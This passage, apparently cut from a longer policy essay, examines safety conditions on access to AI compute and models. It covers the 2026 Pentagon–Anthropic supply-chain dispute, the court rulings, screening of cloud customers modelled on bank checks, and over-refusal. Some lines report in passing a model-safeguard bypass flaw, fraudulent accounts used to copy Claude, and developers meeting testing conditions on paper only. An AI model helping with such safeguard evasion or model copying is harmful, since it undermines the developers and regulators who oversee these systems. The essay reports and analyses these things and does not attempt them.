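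Another remedy is for gatekeepers to share assessments. If two cloud companies, a health data body and an investor each required a separate $100,000 assessment, a start-up would pay $400,000. One certificate that all four accepted might cost $150,000. No such certificate seems to exist for AI developers, but Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* (2024) describes a CSIS researcher's similar proposal for exports. Under the proposal, the government would build a network of approved sellers and logistics companies, some of which would have to earn a compliance certificate and send BIS monthly reports on suspicious consignments.

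If gatekeepers all accept the same certificate, companies avoid repeat assessments, but the first certificate still costs the same for a company of any size. Errors would also do more harm, because a start-up wrongly refused a certificate would be shut out by every gatekeeper, and a certificate granted in error would mislead them all. Large firms would have more staff to send to the committees that write the standard, and could make it resemble their existing practices.

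Regulators can also ask less of small companies. The OECD's guidance lets a company adapt its due diligence to its size and the severity of the risks. This is sensible for most start-ups, since a ten-person company can't run six formal steps for every customer. It works less well for a ten-person company with a model that can help design viruses, because the danger doesn't depend on the number of employees. Large customers may also pass their own duties down to small suppliers, as contractors feared in their comments on the GSA's draft clause. A size threshold can also discourage growth, as in France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees and an unusual number of firms stop at 49.

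Public compute lowers the cost of entry directly, though most awards are small compared with the $2 million cost of a serious compliance programme. Britain's $40,000 award for small companies equals only 2% of that cost, though its largest awards exceed it. For the many companies in between, a public agency might help more by running the safety tests itself, because it could spread the cost of expert staff and equipment over hundreds of applicants.

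### Concentration without conditions

The AI industry was already concentrated before anyone attached safety conditions to compute. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, mainly because chips and data centres cost so much. An entrant that can't raise $140 million for a training run won't reach the frontier, however light the conditions are. Conditions could still hurt smaller companies that build on other people's models, so this reply to the objection is strongest where thresholds are high enough to exempt them.

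Supporters of conditions also point out that investors dislike uncertainty, whether it comes from regulators or from a lack of rules. The GDPR studies partly support this view, since they attribute the harm to unclear requirements as well as costly ones. In the CSIS survey, 71% of companies named a lack of transparency as a main problem, and 85% said they now allow for licensing delays when planning sales. A stable condition with a firm deadline might therefore deter less investment than a milder one that keeps changing.

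Accidents can deter investment too, although the evidence for this in AI is thin. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. But Waymo, a competitor with a better safety record, had raised $5.6 billion in October 2024. The accident badly damaged Cruise but did not deter investors from driverless cars in general.

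## The objection that conditions give governments and suppliers too much power

Civil-liberties critics and many governments outside the United States worry more about whoever controls access than about the recipient, which most arguments for access conditions treat as the danger. An official who controls something a company depends on may be able to demand what no legislature would enact, change the demand without a hearing, and use that power for any purpose, including making AI less safe. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed an AI developer to drop limits on how the military could use its models, and punished it when it refused.

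### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

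The military had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

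On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, and would stop it from working with the military's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

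Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March under two laws, and the department then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

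### What the government feared

In his four-page memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He complained that the company wanted terms stricter than the law, had sought a role in approving operations, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also wrote that its leaders had questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this complaint to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

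The government's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital technology. Hegseth said that the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the military does. Civil-liberties critics make the same objection to private gatekeepers, and Anthropic's limits were an access condition written by a private company. But the department could have met this objection by buying from another supplier.

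It went much further, which greatly increased its leverage. The contract was worth up to about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that. Anthropic still refused, perhaps because of conscience or reputation, which the first section's model leaves out. A developer that cared less about the limits, or that couldn't survive such a loss, would probably have complied.

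### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of the two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was planning any sabotage. The department remained free to choose another supplier, but she found that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company.

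The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as needed, and the majority held that no bad motive was required. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't use an old version forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

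Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, pointing out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Bot Mutiny reports that she also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided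 by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies and its private dealings with defence contractors, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

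### The broadband order and the Constitution

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Five months later, President Trump tried to discourage such laws through an executive order. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and to make states with such laws ineligible for the broadband grant money left over after they had paid to build networks. This leftover money is the $21 billion mentioned in the first section. The order also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

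*South Dakota v. Dole*, the drinking-age case from the first section, sets most of the tests for such a condition. Besides limiting unrelated conditions and compulsion, it requires that the spending serve the general welfare, that the condition be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, and that the condition not require the state to violate the Constitution.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that a condition Congress had placed on funding amounted to compulsion. Congress had threatened to withdraw all of a state's federal funding for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for poor people, unless the state extended the programme to many more adults. A state that refused could have lost more than 10% of its entire budget, compared with less than half of 1% for South Dakota in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

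The broadband condition would probably survive the compulsion test, because $21 billion is about 0.7% of the roughly $3 trillion that state governments spend each year. It does worse on clarity, because Congress created the programme in 2021 and states made their plans years before anyone mentioned AI laws. The connection to the money's purpose is also weak. The order's justification is that conflicting state rules would hold back AI applications that depend on fast networks, but a law on biased hiring software has very little to do with laying cable. In *Dole*, Congress set the condition, whereas here the president is adding one to money that Congress has already approved.

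As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the broadband condition. The condition could still influence states, since a legislator voting on an AI bill has to consider whether the bill might cost the state its grant.

Private recipients have a different protection. The government once made groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they took its money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court held that the government can decide what its money pays for, but can't use the money to control what a recipient says outside the programme. A public agency could therefore require the X-ray start-up to test the model it trains on free computing time, but not to declare support for AI licensing. In 2020 the Court held that the American groups' foreign affiliates had no such protection, which suggests that a foreign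 company facing conditions on American chips couldn't rely on it either.

### Limits in European law

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have happened this way in Europe. That is plausible for decisions by EU institutions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies the right to be heard before an EU body takes a measure against them, and to be given reasons for it. Restrictions on the freedom to run a business must have a basis in law and be proportionate, and courts can review them.

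The EU also has a version of the *Dole* test. Since 2021 it has been able to withhold budget money from member states that violate the rule of law. Hungary and Poland challenged the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022 because it applies only where the violation has a genuine link to the sound management of EU money. That December, after Hungary had a chance to respond, the member states suspended about €6.3 billion of its funding. A similar test would probably rule out cutting a region's farm subsidies because of its AI policy.

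The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, which can include cloud providers, to give customers specific reasons for suspending their accounts over stored material that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The rule doesn't help developers that a company refuses to accept as customers.

Defence is the main gap, because national ministries buy most military technology and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A European developer in Anthropic's position would depend mostly on its own country's law.

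### Access to models by letter and secret threshold

Governments can also restrict access to finished AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how quickly the US government moved in June 2026. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before anyone else outside the developer. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Secretary ordered the company by letter to suspend access to that model and a related one, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer.

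The government cited national security and a disputed flaw that might let adversaries bypass the model's safeguards. That may have been a good reason to act. But the letter took effect without public debate, and customers in allied countries lost a product they were paying for because of a dispute they had no part in.

Other rules for advanced models also took shape with little public detail. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that in May the White House was considering mandatory evaluations before release, which one official compared to the approval of new drugs. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the government and AI companies were working on a process with many confidential details.

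Officials have some reason to keep a detailed threshold secret, because it might reveal which capabilities they fear most, and developers could train models to stay just below it. But secrecy makes it hard for developers to plan and prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats friendly and critical companies equally. A government could publish the kinds of capability it tests for, who decides and how long a decision takes, while keeping only the test questions secret. RUSI contrasts the American scheme with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out when the AI Office can demand information from a developer or evaluate its model.

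A "voluntary" scheme may also be hard to refuse. RUSI notes that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to say no. It thinks a shared standard would help developers resist pressure they now face individually.

### Countries that depend on foreign suppliers

Foreign governments also object that they and their citizens have no vote on American conditions. The remote-access rule of November 2026 singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

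Such pressure can change a country's laws. In July 2025, while American officials were worried about chips passing through Malaysia to China, Malaysia began requiring companies to give at least 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The Malaysian government may well have wanted to stop smuggling anyway, but it was also protecting its access to future American chips. None of the five countries appears to have formally challenged the November rule by early December. They could bring a case at the World Trade Organization, but the United States would invoke the national security exception, and the organisation's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

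Many governments have responded by investing in their own AI. RUSI describes a European Commission package that includes a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. It also describes a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The suspension of Fable 5 strengthened the European case for such investment by showing that allied users could lose a model overnight. Microsoft had already tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there.

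India and many African countries cite unequal access to AI resources as well as the risk of being cut off. India made wider access a theme of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, and subsidises chip rental for its researchers and companies. An African declaration signed in Kigali in 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, including computing infrastructure. Its supporters fear that countries without computing power will have to accept whatever languages, prices and terms foreign suppliers choose.

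Owning a data centre protects a country if a foreign cloud company closes its account, but the United States can still refuse to license the country's next order of chips. RUSI accepts that full independence is unrealistic.

### Safeguards against the gatekeeper

Supporters of conditions reply that these are reasons to limit the gatekeeper's discretion, not to abandon conditions. They would require the gatekeeper to publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions, decide within a fixed time and allow appeals to an independent reviewer. Existing schemes vary widely in these respects.

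| Scheme | Criteria | Reasons and hearing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU health data permits | Set out in a regulation | Written reasons for a refusal | Courts |
| US chip export licences | Published, with wide discretion | Notice of a planned refusal, then 20 days to reply | Within the Commerce Department; very limited in court |
| US supply-chain law of 2018 | Published but very broad | Before exclusion, unless the matter is urgent | D.C. Circuit |
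| US preview of advanced models | Classified threshold | None published | None published |

The health data scheme has the strongest protections, though nobody has yet tested them in practice. Both it and American export licensing set deadlines for decisions, but BIS seems to miss its deadlines often. Export licensing otherwise looks reasonable for individual applications. However, BIS makes its largest changes through new rules, which exporters can't challenge through the appeal process.

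The Anthropic dispute is good evidence for holding a hearing first. Michael's main fear was that the company would interfere with Claude during an operation. Once Anthropic could answer in court, it showed that it had no access to models the department was already using. Michael repeated the fear in a sworn statement on 17 March, but in his next one, a week later, he left it out and discussed only the risk from new versions. A meeting in February could have settled the point before the government told more than a dozen agencies to stop using Claude.

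The D.C. Circuit held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic got to respond later and Hegseth rejected its request to reconsider. An appeal offers much less protection if the person who made the decision also hears it. An independent tribunal would be better for appeals over permits or licences, if it had staff who understood the technology. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has similarly separated roles, with an outside ethics council publishing recommendations and the central bank deciding whether to exclude a company.

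Legislation alone would not have protected Anthropic, since Congress had passed both laws that Hegseth used. The judges reached different results largely because one law refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". A law that creates an access condition should therefore state the condition's purpose and limit the penalty to the resource in question, so that a developer who refuses a contract loses only that contract. It could also forbid officials from using a safety condition to make a developer remove safeguards.

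All of this takes time, and a gatekeeper sometimes has to act quickly. If BIS gave a smuggler 20 days' notice, the chips would be gone. But an emergency exception is easy to abuse. The Pentagon claimed urgency after months of negotiations, while planning to keep using Claude for up to six more months. A sensible compromise would let officials suspend access immediately, but the suspension would lapse after, say, 30 days unless they persuaded an independent body to extend it.

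## Can private companies screen customers accurately? Lessons from sanctions and money-laundering rules

Checks on cloud customers help only if the company refuses the right ones. It can err by accepting a customer it should have refused or by refusing a lawful one. These two errors determine p and q in the first section's model. If a gatekeeper cuts off compliant and non-compliant recipients equally often, nobody gains by complying. Cloud companies have little experience of screening customers, but governments have for decades required banks to identify their customers and turn some away.

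### How a bank checks a customer

When a company applies for an account at an American bank, the bank collects its registration papers and compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with the government's sanctions lists. Its software also looks for near matches, since a Russian or Arabic name can have several English spellings. A lawful customer with a common name may therefore set off an alert that an employee has to investigate.

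The bank also asks who the customer's beneficial owners are, then scores the customer's risk based on its country, its industry and whether any owner holds public office. A high score should lead to more questions at the start and closer monitoring afterwards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, calls this the "risk-based approach".

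If a payment later looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the US Treasury, and the law forbids it from telling the customer. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

Sanctions law leaves less room for judgement. Liability is strict, so a bank can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. The Treasury also treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of it, such as two businessmen with 25% each, even if the company isn't on a list. The rule covers indirect ownership too, so if a sanctioned person owns 60% of one company, which owns half of another, both count as sanctioned. But a sanctioned person who owns 49% of a company doesn't trigger the rule, even if they run it.

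BIS adopted the same 50% test for its Entity List in September 2025, then suspended it about six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. Its remote-access rule of November 2026 is based instead on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

### An experiment with fictitious customers

The best evidence on wrongful acceptance comes from firms that set up shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. International rules require that the authorities be able to find out who owns such a company, which in practice depends on whether the firm that sold it asked for identification. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask. They posed as 21 invented consultants who each wanted to buy a company, and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries.

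Each email asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers chose at random which version a firm received. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the sender came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, the sender was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Pakistan who worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia. Other versions offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned the penalties for breaking the rules.

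The table gives the results for the international sample, which included few American firms. The remaining firms refused or asked for weaker identification, such as an uncertified copy of a passport.

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Asked for no identification | Asked for certified identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
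| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |

Across the whole experiment, firms didn't ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they didn't ask for any. One American firm offered the apparent terrorist financier an anonymous company for an extra $25.

Findley and colleagues stress that firms asked for certified documents less often when the customer looked corrupt, but most of that drop came from firms that didn't reply. Among firms that did reply, 33% asked the corrupt-looking customer for certified documents and 34% asked the low-risk one. The firms seem to have been indifferent to the risk rather than seeking out corrupt customers.

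Some firms may have ignored emails as a way of refusing customers. To check, the researchers sent a harmless question to firms that had never replied, and more than 90% ignored that too. They conclude that risk had little to do with the silence. That is true of most of it, but the researchers assigned the emails at random, so firms probably were responding to risk when they ignored risky customers 9 to 13 percentage points more often, and this made up most of the little screening they did.

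The most surprising result was that firms in tax havens were the strictest about identification. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one that offered a company without asking for identification, but only 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In a separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. Firms in tax havens also responded when an email cited international law (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017, *Anonymous shell companies*).

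The likely explanation is that rich countries had pressed tax havens to license and inspect these firms, while the United States neither licensed nor inspected its own. This suggests that private screening of compute customers can work if a government checks the screeners. But a country's written laws are a poor guide to how well its firms screen. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the strictness of each country's laws with its firms' behaviour in the experiment in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, and found that the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

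A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement after a decade of new rules. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round used a new list of firms, so the apparent decline in screening may reflect the new sample. Many countries had meanwhile created public registers of company owners, but they often did not check the entries, and the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", as an owner.

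Banks face much stricter supervision, so the team tested them too. The researchers set up real shell companies, because lying to a bank can be a crime. *Behavioural Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes about 15,000 approaches to 5,000 banks and branches, with the companies' stated turnover ranging from $500,000 to $30 million. The team also asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

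*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), a summary of the published study, reports that banks hardly distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, or between large and small ones. The researchers' explanation is that bank staff follow scripts that don't change with the customer. The experiment covers only the first exchange of emails, and a bank might find problems later, before it opens an account. About three-quarters of the banks ignored a harmless test email, so the results describe only the minority that answer strangers.

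### Customers refused by mistake

Banks often react to risk by dropping a whole category of customers instead of examining each one. This over-refusal is called "de-risking" in banking.

The clearest numbers concern correspondent banking, in which a large international bank handles foreign payments for a smaller one. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of national banking authorities and three-quarters of large international banks reported a decline in these relationships. The Bank for International Settlements counted about a fifth fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011, although the value of payments had grown. It also found that banks had withdrawn most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Regulators therefore wanted some of this withdrawal, but honest importers in those countries lost access as well.

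Migrants and charities have had similar trouble. In another World Bank survey from 2015, 28% of the companies that send migrants' money home and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. A 2017 survey of American charities that work abroad found that two-thirds had problems with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and only 6% had lost an account, which suggests that counting closed accounts misses most of the harm.

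None of these surveys shows how many refused customers were dangerous. Banks also drop customers who bring in too little money, and compliance costs make more customers unprofitable. The dispute over account closures has become political in the United States. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, distinguishes closures that officials ask for directly from those that happen because rules make a customer harder to serve. Thomson Reuters describes the dispute as being about whether banks rely on documented analysis of each customer or avoid whole categories of customers.

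### Why rare targets are hard to find

Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are prohibited, and its check catches 90% of the prohibited customers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The evidence above suggests that real checks are less accurate than this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Lawful | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

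Fewer than 2% of the flagged customers are prohibited, because lawful customers are so numerous that the check wrongly flags many of them. A second, independent check of the same quality would cut the flagged group to about 33, of whom 8 would be prohibited. That is a big improvement, but about three in four flagged customers would still be lawful, and the bank would miss two prohibited customers instead of one.

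Whether the bank investigates the 509 flagged customers or refuses them all depends on the cost of investigating. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 from each lawful customer and is fined $1 million for each prohibited one it serves. The expected penalty is then about $17,700 per flagged customer, so the bank won't serve any of them without investigating. If a full investigation costs $500 and always gives the right answer, the bank spends $254,500 to keep customers worth $500,000. If it costs $1,500, the bank saves money by refusing all 509.

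Real penalties can be far larger. BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014 for violating US sanctions. It had deliberately hidden the transactions, and an honest mistake would have cost much less. But a compliance officer who approves a doubtful customer can't be sure how regulators will see it later, while turning away a charity brings no fine. The ITR Foundation's *The Cost of an Unforgiving Compliance System*, which advocates lighter rules, adds that the secrecy of suspicious-activity reports makes banks less open with customers. Customers who don't know why they were refused can't correct a mistake.

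### What the rules cost and recover

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities probably seized around 0.2% of it. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol calculated that complying with money-laundering rules worldwide cost more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money recovered.

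These figures are uncertain because nobody can observe the total amount of dirty money, and many estimates of compliance costs come from surveys by companies that sell compliance software. Banks would also do some of the same checks anyway to protect themselves from fraud, so the rules don't cause all of those costs. Most importantly, recovered money is a poor measure of success. A rule that scared every criminal away from banks would recover nothing, and investigators use bank records to solve crimes that involve little money. Pol's ratio therefore doesn't prove that the rules fail, though defenders of the rules have no good estimate of how much crime the rules prevent.

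### Large compute customers are easier to screen

A provider that checks only customers near the frontier has a much easier task than a bank. Suppose 50 customers rent enough chips to cross a high threshold, and five of them are prohibited. The check from the bank example would flag about seven, of whom four or five would be prohibited. The provider could afford to investigate all seven thoroughly, because a $100,000 investigation costs little compared with the $140 million a customer spends on a training run.

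Revenue on that scale could also tempt a provider to overlook problems. The bank experiment suggests that money matters less than either argument implies, since banks treated a company with a turnover of $30 million much like one with $500,000. A regulator therefore shouldn't expect providers to examine large customers closely just because the providers can afford to.

A 2024 American proposal to require identity checks on every foreign cloud account would have left cloud providers, like banks, looking for a few targets among a very large number of customers. Companies that sell access to finished models already face this problem. *KYC in the LLM Era*, a blog post by Didit, which sells identity checks, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models' abilities. The accounts had 16 million exchanges with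 Claude, an average of fewer than 700 each, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. Two months later Anthropic began asking for passports and selfies. Many platforms do less. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the account identification that model platforms use from the full identity checks that banking regulators require.

### Shell companies and resellers

Shell companies can hide a customer's real owner from compute providers, as they do from banks. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the companies was a "preferred partner" of Nvidia and that the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. A search for the parent's name would not have found the renamed company. Governments also make screening mistakes. *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* (Tom's Hardware)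 describes approved buyers with empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

Some sellers' checks depend heavily on what the customer tells them. Edgevana, which sells computing hardware, uses an online form called *Export-compliance KYC* that takes about 15 minutes. It asks the customer to name everyone who owns at least 25% of the business, describe the intended use, and name a person who can legally certify the answers. Edgevana then reviews the form. A business owned equally by five partners would not have to list any of them as owners. The form may be enough for an honest customer, but Britain's company register shows that declarations are unreliable when nobody verifies them.

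Resellers make screening harder because the cloud company sees only the reseller's account. President Trump's 2021 order on cloud identity checks warned that foreign resellers make it easier for foreign actors to "evade detection", as quoted by LowEndBox, a site about cheap hosting. In 2024 Reuters found procurement documents showing that Shenzhen University had paid an intermediary for access to restricted Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud. This was legal at the time, but it shows how a provider can serve an end user it has never checked.

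*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that requiring cloud companies to verify their users and report them to the government would close this gap. It would help investigators, who now have very little information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia, but much less information about whether they rent from clouds in the United States. However, the shell-company experiments suggest that requiring verification achieves little unless someone tests whether companies do it.

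Screening is also harder when customers split their work among providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year, probably with the help of an information-sharing platform. The reports would help identify patterns, but a 90-day training run could start and finish between two of them. American banks have legal protection when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other, and cloud companies would need similar protection.

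*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free monitoring software. This may help catch smuggled chips, but monitoring a chip doesn't reveal who ultimately owns the company that rents it.

### The risk of over-refusal in compute

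The remote-access rule gives data centres good reasons to be too cautious. Its "knowledge" test is more forgiving than strict liability, but Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made "contestable" statements about whether past remote access by Chinese companies was legal. An operator that fears penalties for sales it thought were lawful may refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including a start-up with one small Chinese investor. It is too early to know how common this will be.

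Identity checks also expose lawful customers to data theft. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reports that a breach at IDScan.net, an identity-checking company, exposed scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. A criminal service then offered such scans for sale. Stolen documents can help an impostor pass another company's check, so a badly protected database makes future screening less reliable. Members of Congress have asked identity-checking companies to collect less data and keep it for less time, whereas the 2024 cloud proposal would have made providers keep their records for years. A provider could reduce this risk by recording that it had checked a passport and deleting the scan, though investigators would then have less evidence.

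### Safe harbours and appeals

A safe harbour protects a company from punishment if it has taken certain steps. For a cloud company, these might be confirming a customer's owners from independent records, asking about resale, and investigating sudden changes in use. If a prohibited customer still got through, the company would have to close the account and report it, but wouldn't pay a fine. In the bank example, cutting the expected penalty for a flagged customer from $17,700 to below $1,000 would make it worthwhile for the bank to serve all the flagged customers, including the nine prohibited ones as well as the 500 lawful ones. The steps therefore have to include properly investigating anyone the first check flags.

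Companies may complete the required screening steps without thinking. Marcus Pleyer, then president of FATF, complained in 2021 that most banks and supervisors "take a basic tick-box approach", as Findley, Gullo and colleagues report. Reducing penalties may be safer than waiving them. The US Treasury cuts the starting penalty for a sanctions violation roughly in half if the company reports it voluntarily, which rewards companies for reporting violations but still gives them a reason to avoid them.

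Providers could also send doubtful cases to the government and rely on its answers. This would suit large compute orders, which are few and valuable, but it would be too slow for a customer who wants $50 of computing time the same day. Given BIS's record on deadlines, even large customers might wait months.

Refused customers need rights too, because a safe harbour protects only the provider. In August 2025 President Trump ordered that banking decisions rest on "individualized objective and risk-based analyses", according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield*. A similar rule for compute would, for example, stop a provider from rejecting every customer from Malaysia. Providers could tell refused customers the main reason, let them correct errors such as a mistaken name match, and have someone who didn't make the first decision review the case within two weeks. Providers could withhold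 details that would help a smuggler, as long as an independent reviewer could see them.

Regulators would also need to know how often providers make each kind of mistake. Nobody appears to have published a test of GPU clouds' identity checks in 2025 or 2026. Saturn Cloud, a company in the business, says in its *GPU Cloud Comparison Report* that neoclouds typically let a customer sign up, add a payment method and start using GPUs within minutes. That leaves little time for an ownership check, though large orders usually go through sales staff. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* draws on detailed technical tests and interviews, but these examine how well providers run their systems, not which customers they refuse.

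A regulator could adapt the shell-company experiment. For example, it could set up 200 real companies, 100 with a hidden prohibited owner and 100 with a lawful but unfamiliar owner, and have each try to rent the same number of chips. A provider that refused at least 90 of the companies with prohibited owners and no more than five of the others could keep its safe harbour for another year.

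## Do conditions change conduct or only paperwork?

Even a gatekeeper that turns away the right customers may not change the conduct of those it accepts. Suppose a cloud company rents large clusters only to developers that test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could satisfy the company by changing how it builds models or by changing only the paperwork it files.

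### Three levels of checking

A check can establish that a document exists, that a process ran, or that the recipient achieved an outcome. The table shows the testing requirement at each of these three levels.

| What the check establishes | Evidence | How an unsafe developer could pass |
|---|---|---|
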